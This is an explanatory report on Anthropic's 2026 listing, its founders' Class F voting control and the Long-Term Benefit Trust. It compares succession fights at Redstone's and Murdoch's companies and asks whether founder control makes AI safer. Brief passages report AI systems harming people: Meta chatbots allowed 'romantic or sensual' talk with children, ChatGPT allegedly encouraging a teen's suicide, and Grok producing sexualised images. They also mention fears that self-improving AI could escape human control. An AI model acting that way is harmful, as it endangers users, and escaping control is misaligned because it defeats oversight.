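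The trust's stock has no expiry date, and while it exists, a hostile buyer could win only three of the seven board seats. If the trust's stock also disappears, the staggered board matters much more. A buyer would then need four seats, but normally no more than three are up for election in one year, so taking control would require two annual elections.

Anthropic has planned for the possibility that the trust loses its stock or that the stock passes to someone who does not share the mission. Directors would still have to follow the charter's public benefit provisions. Those provisions are a weak replacement for the trust, since a new majority of directors would decide for themselves how to balance profit against everything else.

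### From 10% of the equity to 2%

The seven founders each owned about 240 million Class A shares when Anthropic filed its prospectus, for a total of about 1.68 billion. If the charitable fund's 846.8 million shares were 5% of the company, there were about 16.9 billion shares, and the founders owned roughly 10%. The offering price and valuation imply about 18.1 billion shares after the listing, of which the founders would own 9.3%.

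The founders have pledged to give away 80% of their Anthropic equity. Inquisitr's *Anthropic IPO raises record $81 billion at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026) values the gift at $112 billion at the offering price. They would keep 336 million shares, or about 2% of the company. Lichtenberg says each founder could give away up to 98% and still have a say over the controlling vote.

| Founders' position | Shares | Share of equity | General vote through Class F |
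| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At the listing | 1.68 billion | 9.3% | 50.1% |
| After giving away 80% | 336 million | 1.9% | 50.1% |
| After giving away 98% | 34 million | 0.2% | 50.1% |

The wedge grows from about 41 percentage points to 48 after the pledged gift. These figures exclude the votes on the founders' own Class A shares. If all seven voted those shares the same way, they would have at least 54.7% of the general vote at the listing and about 51% after the gift.

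With ordinary ten-vote shares, the founders would have had to choose between the pledge and their majority. If their 9.3% of the equity had carried ten votes a share and every other share one vote, they would have had 50.6% of the vote. They would have lost control after almost any gift, and after giving away 80% of their shares they would have had about 16% of the vote. The Class F share removes this conflict and addresses the complaint that generous founders lose control under ownership thresholds, but only by removing nearly all connection between votes and equity.

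Suppose a decision lowers Anthropic's value by $15 billion, or 1%. At the listing, the founders would lose about $1.4 billion. After the gift, they would lose about $280 million, or $40 million each, and other shareholders would bear the rest. The founders' loss would be the same whether the decision was to fund a vanity project or to delay a dangerous model.

The founders would still have an interest in the share price after the gifts, because each would keep about $4 billion of stock at the offering price. Until they make the gifts, founders who care about the causes they have promised to fund also have a reason to want a high share price, since an expensive safety measure that lowered it would leave less for those causes.

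### Palantir's Class F stock

The Information called the plan "Palantir-style" because Palantir's three founders also have Class F shares whose votes do not depend on how many ordinary shares they own. The number of Class F votes at Palantir adjusts so that the founders, counting their other shares, normally have 49.999999% of the total. They must together keep at least 100 million Palantir shares. Anthropic's founders have a slightly stronger position on general votes, because Class F alone gives them a majority and their Class A votes add to it.

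The founders' control over the board differs much more. Palantir's founders have nearly half of the votes for every director, which in practice should let them choose the whole board unless almost every other shareholder opposes them. Anthropic's founders choose only three of seven directors. Palantir also uses a minimum shareholding to keep its founders' money at stake, while Anthropic relies mainly on its founders continuing to work at the company. A founder could give away nearly all their Anthropic stock and stay in the Founder LLC, but could lose their place by resigning, even if they still held a lot of stock.

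Anthropic resembles the New York Times Company, where a family's stock elects 70% of the directors. At both companies, people who are supposed to protect a purpose choose most of the board. But the New York Times family also has a financial stake in the company, while Anthropic's trustees are meant to have none in Anthropic.

### Anthropic's reasons and warnings

Anthropic says the seven founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission" and cites sacrifices the company has already made. It limited access to Mythos Preview, a model especially powerful in cybersecurity, and has not built image or video generators because it wanted the computing power for research and safety.

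These examples are some evidence that the founders will forgo revenue, but poor evidence that they needed 50.1% of the vote to do so, because Anthropic made both choices before they had it. Private investors accepted both, possibly because sales were growing so fast that the lost revenue mattered little. Public investors might be less patient after a bad year, which would make the founders' votes more useful.

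A better argument for founder control is that it can block takeovers. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), an Associated Press report, Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis says Musk's offer for Twitter was so high that its directors would have breached their duties by refusing it, even if they had distrusted him as an owner. Directors of a public benefit corporation can consider what a buyer would do with the company, and Anthropic's founders could also refuse a sale as shareholders. This is a sensible protection for a company that fears its AI could fall into the wrong hands.

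Anthropic warns in its prospectus that its structure may lead to decisions that conflict with "short-, medium-, or long-term financial interests" and reduce the value of Class A shares. Google's founders also told investors in 2004 to expect sacrifices, but they promised that patience would be rewarded, and Anthropic makes no such promise. Anthropic also tells Class A holders that they generally cannot affect any shareholder vote "regardless of how they vote".

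Because the trust elects most of the board, Anthropic counts as a controlled company under Nasdaq's rules and is exempt from having a fully independent nominating committee. It has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on that committee. This transfers little power, because the trust can still elect whomever it chooses to its four seats. But it is awkward that an independent body's control allows a founder to help nominate directors.

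### Doubts about the mission's guardians

In the same Associated Press report, Sarah Kreps, director of Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, said the real test would come when public benefit "becomes costly". She also worried that people in Silicon Valley sincerely believe whatever they do is good for humanity. If she is right, even a sincere founder can depart from the mission without noticing.

Profit is much easier to measure than benefit to humanity. Suppose Anthropic released a risky model because it thought a less careful competitor would otherwise lead the field. Its directors could say that the release served the mission, but they could also say that about a decision to delay. Directors with a duty to balance several interests can't completely ignore any of them, but the duty rarely determines which decision they should make.

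Delaware law also restricts who can enforce that duty. For a listed company, shareholders generally need stock worth at least $2 million to bring such a suit, or 2% of the company if that is less. This threshold is far lower than SpaceX's 3%, and an investment fund could easily afford it. Someone harmed by Anthropic's AI could not sue to enforce the duty without owning that much stock. OpenAI's foundation, by contrast, answers to California's attorney general for its charitable mission.

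Mowshowitz mainly criticises the trust's membership. He expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left, but thinks it looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". The trust's four current members are Neil "Buddy" Shah, who leads a global health organisation; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. The fifth seat was empty in late October.

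Some of the trustees' experience is relevant. Bernanke has run an institution that must resist short-term pressure, and Stubbs advises the American government on science and national security. But none of the trustees is known mainly for work on AI safety, although Anthropic lists that field first among the trust's intended areas of expertise. In a technical dispute over whether a model was safe to release, they might depend heavily on advice from Anthropic's own staff, including the founders.

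### What investors paid

Anthropic sold its shares at $83 each, above its expected range, according to AP's *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026). The Irish Times' *Anthropic shares jump 17% after record Wall Street listing* (2026) reports that the offering was also larger than planned. The initial sale raised $81.3 billion, which CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* says beat the $75 billion record SpaceX had set in June. Buyers in both offerings, the two largest in history, got almost no power over the companies.

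The banks then used their option to buy more stock. In its closing statement, Anthropic (2026) reports final totals of 1.127 billion Class A shares and $93.5 billion, of which the company received $91.6 billion. Seven technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, separately bought $26 billion of Class N stock.

The share price rose to $97.17 on the first day. Buyers in the offering would apparently have paid up to $16 billion more for the same shares, so objections to the founders' votes clearly did not leave Anthropic short of demand. Up to 20% of the offering was for individual investors (Revell, 2026, *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*). Such investors seldom vote their shares or campaign for governance changes.

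Investors could buy Anthropic shares only on these terms, and many may have disliked the voting structure but liked the business enough to invest anyway. Strong demand therefore does not show that they thought the structure was harmless. If founder control had lowered the company's value by 5%, the discount would be nearly $80 billion, but nobody could see it in the price because there is no identical company with ordinary voting rights for comparison.

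The Class N sale comes a little closer to such a comparison. Those seven companies paid $83 a share for stock without votes, the same price the public paid for stock with votes. At Alphabet, voting shares have usually cost slightly more than nonvoting ones. But several of the Class N buyers supply Anthropic with chips or computing, so they may have had commercial reasons to invest. Their shares also generally gain a vote when sold to an unaffiliated buyer, and a Class A vote is worth little while the founders can outvote everyone else.

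## When a controller dies, declines or leaves: the Redstone companies and today's founders

Anthropic's founders lose their majority if too few of them remain. Many other controllers have left their succession to private trusts, which outsiders learn about mainly through lawsuits. The fullest public record concerns Sumner Redstone, whose family company, National Amusements, controlled the media groups Viacom and CBS. Both had voting Class A shares and non-voting Class B shares. Viacom (2016) reported in an August announcement that National Amusements held about 80% of the votes at each company, with 10% of Viacom's equity and 8.6% of CBS's.

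### Redstone's decline

Redstone turned 91 in May 2014. A CBS shareholder later sued over the company's continued payments to him, and Bouchard (2018), in *Feuer v. Redstone*, summarised the allegations. Redstone joined three board meetings by telephone in the second half of 2014 and said only "Hello Everyone". He did not speak at three of the four meetings in 2015. The pay committee still gave him a $9 million bonus for 2014. CBS also paid his salary of $1.75 million a year until he resigned as executive chairman in February 2016, then made him chairman emeritus at $1 million a year.

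CBS could have ended Redstone's employment at any time. Bouchard, the Delaware judge, let claims over Redstone's salary go ahead because the board had allegedly never considered dismissing him, as Morris James explains. He rejected the challenge to the bonus on procedural grounds, because most directors had taken no part in awarding it and the shareholder should therefore have asked them to sue first. The shareholder did not argue that the directors lacked independence, but directors whom a controller can remove have an obvious reason not to ask whether he is still fit for his job.

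### Deciding whether he was incapable

Redstone controlled National Amusements through a trust. Seven trustees were to take over when he died or became incapacitated, and make decisions by majority vote. One of them, Viacom's chief executive Philippe Dauman, told investors in December 2015 that no individual would control the trust (Los Angeles Times' *Viacom CEO Philippe Dauman explains Sumner Redstone succession planning* (2015)).

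The plan required someone to establish that Redstone was incapacitated. His lawyers said this took a court ruling or a document signed by three doctors, according to a report preserved by News Sniffer. An estate-planning article in Financial Advisor said instead that the trust named nobody to decide and that only a court could do so.

A psychiatrist who examined Redstone in early 2016 reportedly found that he lacked mental capacity. But on 9 May a California judge dismissed a case brought by his former caretaker. The law presumed he had capacity, and her expert had not proved that he was unable to replace her as his healthcare agent. The judge expressly made no final finding about Redstone's mind.

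Eleven days later, Dauman and another trustee, George Abrams, learned by fax that Redstone had removed them (Fortune (2016)). In June, Redstone and National Amusements replaced five Viacom directors, including Dauman. They did so to give Redstone and his daughter Shari a solid majority of the 11-member board, according to Fortune (2016).

The people who knew Redstone best all had something to gain from a particular finding about his mental capacity, and both sides contradicted themselves. Dauman and Abrams sued in Massachusetts, alleging that he had dementia, though less than six months earlier Dauman had testified that Redstone was "engaged, attentive and as opinionated as ever". Redstone's lawyers said in their petition over the trust that there was no evidence of incapacity. But in October, after the dispute was over, a complaint in his name against the former caretaker and others alleged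 that he had declined severely since 2014 and was "easily duped, confused and manipulated".

A Delaware judge let Viacom's ousted directors stay on the board while the case was pending (Fortune (2016)). A Massachusetts judge ordered the release of Redstone's medical records but refused an immediate examination (Fortune (2016)).

Redstone's side had prepared for a possible ruling that he lacked mental capacity. His law firm, Hueston Hennigan, said his condition had become practically immaterial because a majority of the trustees had ratified his decisions. Even if Dauman and Abrams had remained trustees, they would have had only two of the seven votes. In August 2016 Dauman resigned as chief executive under a settlement, the five new directors joined the board, and the lawsuits ended without a ruling on Redstone's capacity. Viacom's public shareholders held about 90% of the equity but had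 no vote on any of this.

### CBS tries to dilute the family

By 2018 Shari Redstone controlled National Amusements in practice and wanted CBS to merge with Viacom. A special committee of CBS directors decided on 13 May that the merger would not benefit CBS's other shareholders. The committee feared that she would replace the board and force the deal through. It proposed giving every CBS shareholder, including owners of non-voting stock, new voting shares in proportion to their equity. National Amusements would still own 10.3% of CBS, but its share of the votes would fall from about 80% to 17%.

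CBS asked the Delaware court to keep Redstone from interfering until its board could vote. About an hour before the hearing, National Amusements delivered written consents changing CBS's bylaws. Now 90% of the directors would have to approve a dividend at two meetings at least twenty business days apart. National Amusements had chosen three of the 14 directors, so the other 11, or 79% of the board, could not approve a dividend on their own.

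Bouchard refused CBS's request the next day, in *CBS Corporation, et al. v. National Amusements, Inc., et al* (2018). He thought the committee had a serious enough claim that Redstone had breached her duties, partly because CBS had promised investors every year since 2005 that its board would be independent. But a court could reverse any improper step afterwards, and an earlier case had recognised a controller's right to act first to protect control. Other rulings suggested that a board might be allowed to dilute a controller who threatened to exploit the remaining shareholders. Bouchard did not decide whether CBS's plan met that standard.

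The two sides settled in September. CBS cancelled the dividend, and National Amusements reversed its bylaw changes and promised not to propose a merger for two years (MediaPost's *CBS Ousts Moonves, Ends Litigation Against National Amusements*). Six directors who had voted for the dilution left the board (Fortune (2018)). The family gave up one of its three seats, but Redstone helped choose the new directors, and the two companies' independent directors could still start merger talks (Axios' *CBS readies for a new era without Les Moonves* (2018)).

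CBS and Viacom merged in December 2019. In 2025 the Redstone family sold National Amusements, which controlled the merged company, to a group led by David Ellison. Sumner Redstone's voting control therefore passed first to his heirs and then to a buyer he had not chosen.

### The Murdoch heirs

The dispute over Rupert Murdoch's succession was also about his companies' purpose. His family trust gave his four oldest children equal votes in the future control of Fox Corporation and News Corp. Murdoch went to court in Nevada to give control to his son Lachlan, who shares his politics, according to Jamaica Observer's *Murdoch family settles dispute on control of media assets* (2025). Another son, James, had resigned from News Corp's board in 2020 over disagreements about editorial content. With equal votes, James and two sisters could have outvoted Lachlan on the future of Fox News.

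The court blocked the change in December 2024, calling the attempt a "carefully crafted charade" (The Independent's *Murdoch family settles succession battle over media empire* (2025)). The family settled nine months later, with James, Elisabeth and Prudence agreeing to give up their interests for $1.1 billion each. Bloomberg Law's *Murdoch’s $3.3 Billion Succession Deal Hands Lachlan Control* (2025) reported that the deal would preserve the companies' conservative slant.

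Lachlan alone now directs the votes of the remaining family shares, under trusts that run until 2050. News Corp (2025) reported that those shares made up about 33.1% of its own voting stock and 36.2% of Fox's. The old trust had sold some of its voting stock to help pay the departing heirs, so the family gave up some voting power as well as cash to keep the companies' political direction.

The Nevada ruling is encouraging for anyone who relies on written terms, because it held Murdoch to the trust he had created. But the family was able to change the terms that mattered, which determined who would vote, once everyone had agreed on a price.

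### Divorce, debt and tax

Even a healthy controller may have to sell shares. In October 2008, National Amusements sold $233 million of CBS and Viacom stock because falling share prices threatened to put it in breach of its loan terms. The shares it sold were non-voting, so Redstone lost no votes.

Divorce can divide a founder's stock. A settlement can let the founder keep the votes on the spouse's shares, but the spouse might not agree to that. When Jeff Bezos and MacKenzie Scott divorced in 2019, she received a quarter of their Amazon shares and let him keep the voting rights to them.

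The most recent worry at Meta has been tax. Zuckerberg could have owed $12 billion under California's rejected wealth tax (Gioino). Estate tax could be far larger because the top federal rate is 40%, though bequests to a spouse or charity are generally exempt.

Suppose Zuckerberg's heirs had to pay 40% of the value of his stake and could raise the money only by selling ten-vote shares. Selling 40% of the stake would cut their share of the vote from 60.6% to about 47%, and they would lose their majority after selling roughly a third. If half of the stake were non-voting stock, as Meta plans, they could pay the full amount without losing any votes, provided the stapling rules let them sell that stock.

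### What happens to Zuckerberg's votes

Most of Zuckerberg's ten-vote shares belong to holding companies, seven of which signed the October 2026 consent listed in Meta's *Schedule 14C*. He controls part of this structure as sole trustee of a 2006 trust. Redstone's votes also ran through a trust and a private company. If Zuckerberg became incapacitated, private documents would probably determine who voted the shares, and Meta's other shareholders might have to wait for a lawsuit to learn their terms.

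When Facebook went public in 2012, it warned investors that if Mark Zuckerberg died, control could pass to a successor he had designated. Its charter let ten-vote shares keep their extra votes after certain transfers to relatives and family trusts, and SpaceX's terms are similar. Zuckerberg can also keep the votes on stock he gives to charity. He has sole voting power over Meta shares owned by the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative Foundation and by Biohub, a research organisation, although he has no financial interest in those shares.

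If Mark Zuckerberg left Meta, the scheduled release of his stapled shares would stop, but he would keep his shares that carry ten votes each. Facebook's abandoned 2016 plan would eventually have ended his extra votes once he no longer led the company. On this point, it was better for outside shareholders than the 2026 agreement, which has no sunset clause.

### What happens to Page's and Brin's votes

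Google's terms on death were stricter from the start. According to its 2004 prospectus, a holder's ten-vote shares convert into one-vote shares when the holder dies. If Page or Brin has arranged for the other to vote his shares after his death, they convert nine months after he dies instead. Trusts and companies can hold ten-vote stock for estate planning as long as the founder keeps control of it, but an ordinary gift to someone else ends the extra votes.

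On these terms, the death of either founder would end their joint majority. Based on the 2026 figures, Brin would have about 34% of Alphabet's votes if Page died and his shares converted, and Page would have about 35% if Brin died first. That could still be enough for effective control, but the survivor could lose a contested election. Page's or Brin's children could inherit a fortune in Alphabet stock without gaining control of the company.

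The conversion rule depends on death, which is much easier to establish than incapacity. A founder in Redstone's condition would presumably keep his ten-vote shares, and whoever acted for him might be able to vote them. Page and Brin kept their ten-vote shares after leaving executive office.

Like most boards, Meta's and Alphabet's tell shareholders that they plan for the chief executive's succession, but this is separate from planning who will hold the votes. Alphabet's chief executive is not a founder, so the death of Page or Brin would not leave that job vacant. Zuckerberg's death would leave Meta without a chief executive and also transfer control of the board that has to choose the next one. The directors might choose a successor, and Zuckerberg's heirs or trustees might then replace the directors and choose someone else.

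### Whether a mission can be inherited

Founders usually cite their own judgment and commitment when they ask for extra votes. An heir may have neither, so control that outlasts the founder needs a separate justification. Families sometimes provide one. For example, a family that has owned a newspaper for generations may protect its reporting better than a fund manager would, though the Bancroft family sold Dow Jones to Rupert Murdoch's company.

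A founder could use a written purpose to bind heirs and trustees. If a trust's terms require trustees to use their votes for the safe development of AI, they have a legal duty to do so whether or not they share the founder's convictions. This is better than relying on the family's goodwill, but somebody has to enforce the duty. In an ordinary family trust, the beneficiaries are best placed to sue, and they may prefer a higher share price. If they all want to drop the purpose, perhaps nobody will object. A charitable foundation like OpenAI's has an advantage here because a public official can enforce its mission.

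Instructions to trustees are also difficult to word. Lachlan Murdoch's sole control is due to last until 2050, and trustees who held an AI founder's votes for that long would have to apply instructions from the 2020s to technology the founder had never seen. Precise instructions might become useless or even harmful, while vague ones would leave the trustees to follow their own judgment, so it would matter a great deal who the trustees were. A founder's relatives are not an obvious choice for deciding whether an AI system is safe.

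## Whether a controlling founder handles AI risk better than dispersed investors

Shareholders of a large public company may be poorly placed to judge AI safety, since most of them own the stock through funds, know little about the technology and want the price to rise. Supporters of founder control think a founder is more likely than these investors to hold back a dangerous product. Critics think a founder is at least as likely to rush it out, and that nobody could then intervene.

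### What a founder can offer

Suppose a lab learns, a week before a launch, that its new model can help people attack computer networks. If it delayed the launch by three months, it would lose customers and perhaps its lead over a competitor. The chief executive of a widely held company can order the delay, but repeated delays could lead investors to replace the board, a threat that a founder with most of the votes doesn't face.

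Founders of AI labs also tend to understand the technology much better than investors do. Several of Anthropic's founders are researchers who can read the results of a safety test and argue with the people who ran it, which a fund manager with stakes in thousands of companies generally can't do.

Concentrated control also makes it easier to know whom to blame. Mark Zuckerberg is plainly responsible for what Meta releases, though he is only weakly accountable because nobody can dismiss him. But founder control doesn't guarantee that responsibility is clear. Larry Page and Sergey Brin hold a majority of the votes at Alphabet, yet the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a set of expert grades for AI companies, calls it unclear which body inside Google DeepMind could halt a release independently of executives.

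Finally, a controlling founder can block a sale to a less careful buyer, but other structures can do this too. In February 2025, OpenAI's board rejected a $97.4 billion bid from a group led by Elon Musk, although no founder had the votes to block a sale.

### The attempt to remove OpenAI's chief executive

OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman on 17 November 2023, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The board ran the non-profit that then controlled the business, and investors had no right to elect its directors. Formally, it was more independent of investors than the board of almost any listed company.

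Altman's dismissal from OpenAI lasted four days. More than 700 of the company's about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, its largest investor, and investors pressed for his return. He came back, and most of the directors who had removed him left (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*).

Supporters of founder control can take Sam Altman's reinstatement at OpenAI as a warning that a board will give way when enough money and staff are at stake, even if investors cannot vote. But Altman was a co-founder, and if he had held most of the votes, he could have replaced the directors before they fired him. The episode supports founder control only if the founder is the cautious side in the dispute. Even a cautious founder would have had trouble, because voting control cannot stop employees from leaving, as Mira Murati found at Thinking Machines.

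An independent review later concluded that a breakdown in trust, rather than concern about AI safety, led to the dismissal. The crisis is therefore weak evidence of how investors would react if a board delayed a dangerous model. It is better evidence that legal control gives people little power when staff refuse to work for them.

OpenAI has since given its foundation's safety committee the power to halt a release even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. Its agreement with California's attorney general makes this power explicit. Unless the committee halts a release, Altman or someone he designates decides whether a model is safe enough to release, Stokel-Walker reports.

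### Why a founder might take more risk

A controlling founder who misjudges a danger can go on misjudging it, because nobody can overrule or replace them. A founder's aims can also change after investors have invested, as when Musk's xAI gave up its public benefit status.

Founders may also care more than their investors about building superintelligence first. For a pension fund, the lab that comes second can still be an excellent investment, and the fund may own shares in the winner too. A founder who has spent years trying to be first may see second place as a failure, or even as a disaster for humanity if the winner is less careful.

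When Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had previously worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, he said that people there understood the stakes but were "locked in a race to get there first" (City AM, *Anthropic researcher quits as colleague warns AI could ‘kill all humans’*). He thought they believed that nobody else would act responsibly. A founder who believes this can see speed as a form of caution, and extra votes then help the founder stay in the race.

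Dispersed investors are not obviously more careful about AI risk than a controlling founder. Outside shareholders at Meta and Alphabet rejected nearly all the AI-risk proposals put to them, according to estimates that exclude the founders' votes.

### What caution and recklessness cost a founder

Suppose that holding back a model would lower a company's value by $10 billion. A founder with 13.4% of the equity, like Zuckerberg, would lose $1.34 billion, while a founder with 2% would lose $200 million. If both have a majority of the votes, the second has much less financial reason to release the model.

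A founder with a smaller stake also bears less of the cost of recklessness. Suppose that releasing the model immediately would add $10 billion to the company's value, but with a 10% chance of an accident that would cost it $150 billion in lawsuits and lost business. The expected cost of the accident is $15 billion, so on average the release lowers the company's value by $5 billion. The founder with 13.4% would bear $670 million of that loss, and the founder with 2% would bear $100 million. If each values the fame or satisfaction of being first at $500 million, only the founder with 2% will release the model immediately.

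A small stake reduces a founder's financial temptation to approve a dangerous release. If the release would raise the company's value by $10 billion, a founder who owns 2% would gain only $200 million. A wide gap between voting power and ownership therefore weakens the motive of a founder who only wants money, but it leaves an ambitious or self-righteous founder freer to act. The outcome depends more on the founder's character and beliefs than it would if the founder owned most of the stock.

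None of these sums include harm that the company doesn't pay for. If the accident did $1 trillion of damage and courts made the company pay $150 billion, people outside the company would bear the other $850 billion.

### Investors who own the whole market

Some of that outside damage would fall on the company's own investors. Large pension and index funds hold shares in nearly every listed company, so campaigners call them universal owners. Suppose a Meta product adds $10 billion to Meta's value but costs other listed companies $30 billion through fraud and cyberattacks. A fund with 5% of every company gains $500 million on Meta and loses $1.5 billion on the others. Zuckerberg, whose wealth is mostly in Meta, gains $1.34 billion and loses very little. On this argument, diversified investors have more reason than founders to worry about AI's harms.

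James McRitchie, a shareholder campaigner, sued Meta's directors and Zuckerberg, arguing that they had a legal duty to manage the company for diversified shareholders, which in practice meant for the good of the whole economy. He based this on the fact that institutions owned 75% of Meta's publicly traded Class A stock and that the law requires many of them to diversify. The Shareholder Commons, a non-profit that promotes this view of investing, supported the suit, according to *DE Chancery Confirms Fiduciary Duties are Firm-Specific* (2024).

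McRitchie also argued that Zuckerberg and the directors had a conflict of interest because they owned so much Meta stock, and that they therefore had to prove Meta's business model was entirely fair. He alleged that Zuckerberg had refused changes to Facebook's algorithm that would have reduced toxic content but also engagement. McRitchie suggested that Delaware could start by applying the new duty only to companies large enough to affect the economy.

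Laster (2024) dismissed the suit in *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg*, holding that directors owe their duties to shareholders as investors in that company, not as owners of the rest of their portfolios. Laster wrote that this was so basic that no earlier Delaware court had felt the need to say it. He took the problem of outside harm seriously but thought regulation was the right remedy, because a company that disliked strict Delaware rules could incorporate in another state. Directors may still consider harm to society when it threatens the company's long-term value, and they may not break the law to make money.

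Laster noted that companies can adopt McRitchie's idea voluntarily. A charter could limit a company to businesses that don't profit at the economy's expense, or direct the board to serve diversified investors. But Meta could not make either change without Zuckerberg's votes. At a company without a controller, universal owners could elect directors who favoured such a change and then approve it themselves.

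Universal owners' interests also differ from the public's. Laster cites the law professors Marcel Kahan and Edward Rock, who point out that a fund with shares in several competitors might gain if they all produced less and charged more. Among AI labs, this motive could slow a dangerous race, but it could also simply make AI more expensive. A fund also has no financial reason to prevent harm that doesn't affect share prices. If most large investors voted as universal owners, the AI-risk proposals at Meta and Alphabet would presumably have received more votes.

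### Safety grades in 2026

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks, asked seven outside experts to grade nine AI companies on evidence available by 3 June 2026. The table shows six of the companies. The overall score is the average of a company's scores in six areas of safety, on a scale where 4.0 is an A.

| Company | Who had control at the time | Overall | Safety frameworks | Current harms |
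| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | No founder majority; a trust and several classes of investor shared the votes | C+ (2.66) | B- | B- |
| OpenAI | A non-profit foundation | C (2.28) | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | Page and Brin, through Alphabet | C (2.01) | C | C |
| Meta | Zuckerberg | D+ (1.32) | C- | D- |
| xAI | Musk | F (0.65) | D | F |
| DeepSeek | Liang Wenfeng | F (0.47) | F | D- |

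The two companies without a controlling founder, Anthropic and OpenAI, scored highest, with an average of 2.47. The four founder-controlled companies averaged 1.11. Anthropic is in the first group because its founders got their majority only in November 2026, after the grades came out. Counting it as founder-controlled would raise that group's average to 1.42, still well below OpenAI's score.

But founder control cannot explain most of the differences in scores. Founders had a voting majority at both xAI and Google DeepMind's parent company, yet Google DeepMind scored 1.36 points higher than xAI, a gap as large as the one between the two groups' averages. The scores are also slightly circular, since one of the six areas includes company structure. And the reviewers relied mostly on what companies disclose, so a careful but secretive company would score badly.

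Companies with and without a controlling founder commonly publish a safety framework, which is a plan for testing their models and responding to dangerous abilities. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all have one. Microsoft and Amazon, which have one vote per share and no controlling founder, published theirs in early 2025. The institute found that xAI had no procedure linking a breach of its thresholds to a decision about release. It also urged OpenAI to stop its leaders from overriding the company's internal safety group.

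The institute doesn't grade Microsoft or Amazon, the closest examples of big AI developers answerable to dispersed investors. OpenAI is a poor substitute because its investors cannot elect the board.

### Incidents and delayed releases

Serious complaints about young people's safety have arisen both at Meta, which has a controlling founder, and at OpenAI, which does not. In August 2025 Reuters reported that Meta's internal rules had allowed its chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta removed the passages after Reuters asked about them. The same month, the parents of a 16-year-old who had died by suicide sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him. The Future of Life Institute describes a growing number of wrongful-death claims against AI companies, including OpenAI and Google.

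xAI's worst incident fits the worry about founders more closely. Around the start of 2026, people used its Grok chatbot to make sexualised images of real women and, in some cases, children. The company first limited the tool to paying users on X and later added blocks. Musk had promoted Grok as less restricted than its competitors, and a board able to overrule him might have insisted on safeguards sooner. Still, a company can release a careless product without a founder in control.

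The clearest examples of restraint came from the two labs without a controlling founder. Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview after the model found thousands of previously unknown software flaws. OpenAI postponed an open-weight model in July 2025 to run more safety tests, then released it the following month. Some later restrictions came from the government. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend Fable 5, a safeguarded successor to Mythos, within days of its release.

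The lack of comparable examples from Meta and xAI doesn't necessarily mean they were less willing to delay a release, since they may have had fewer models dangerous enough to withhold.

### Promises to pause

In February 2026 Anthropic changed its Responsible Scaling Policy, the rules under which it tests and safeguards its models, and dropped its commitments to pause development unilaterally. According to FoxxeLabs' *AI Safety Alliance Fractures as Companies Abandon Safety Commitments Under Competitive Pressure*, Anthropic argued that the world could become less safe if it paused while less careful developers carried on.

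The argument is reasonable if a pause would only change who builds the next model. But a promise to pause is most useful when keeping it puts the company at a disadvantage, and competition is the most predictable cause of that disadvantage. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who helped grade the companies, told the Future of Life Institute that they had backed away from releasing systems only when appropriate safety measures were in place.

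Anthropic made its change before its founders had extra votes, so those votes did not cause it. The Long-Term Benefit Trust was already in place but did not prevent the change. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta also weakened or abandoned their pledges to pause. Each of the four companies had a different system of control, which suggests that competition influenced them more than their voting rules did. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* calls the situation a trap in which everyone involved seems to believe in the risk, but nobody thinks they can stop alone.

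Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown on 12 September 2026. He warned that swarms of AI agents could take over the internet in as little as six months (Berkowitz, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*). Altman and Musk soon agreed. Within nine hours, the four biggest labs had endorsed slower development (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*).

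None of these endorsements committed a lab to slowing down on its own. By Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic said in its prospectus the next month that it would accept outside evaluators inside the company but wanted other measures to apply across the industry. The Future of Life Institute had made a similar complaint in July about earlier calls for a pause. Each call depended on companies in several countries stopping together under verifiable terms, and none defined what would trigger or end the pause.

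Musk could slow SpaceX's AI work without asking any investor. If founders with that much power still wait for their competitors to slow down first, shareholders are probably not the main obstacle to a slowdown. Founder control might help more after the labs agree to slow down. A founder could then keep the company to the agreement even if investors complained about lost sales, but could also break it without their consent.

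### The campaign against Anthropic

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, a coalition published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which calls Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The signatories accuse Anthropic of racing to build self-improving AI first while warning that it could escape human control. They include safety researchers, mathematicians, lawyers and people who want AI development to go faster. More than 1,000 people signed within a week, according to *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

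*'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) sets out three charges against Anthropic by the Center for AI Safety, which organised the statement. The Center said that Anthropic presents self-improving AI to investors as an advantage, dropped its commitments to pause, and lobbied to weaken AI safety bills. Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus supports the first charge. He describes AI that helps build better AI as Anthropic's core business plan, and says the company expects to lose to its competitors without it.

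Anthropic's basic defence is that humanity is safer with a careful lab among the leaders than without one. It can point to choices such as refusing the Pentagon unrestricted use of its model, which lost it the contract. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers ranked Anthropic first, though they still criticised its military work. Max Tegmark, the institute's chair, and David Krueger, one of the reviewers, later signed the statement against the company. Signing was consistent with ranking Anthropic first, because the best grade was only a C+. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) partly agrees with both the company's critics and its defenders, writing that a lab can be "the best given the alternatives, and insufficient to meet the moment".

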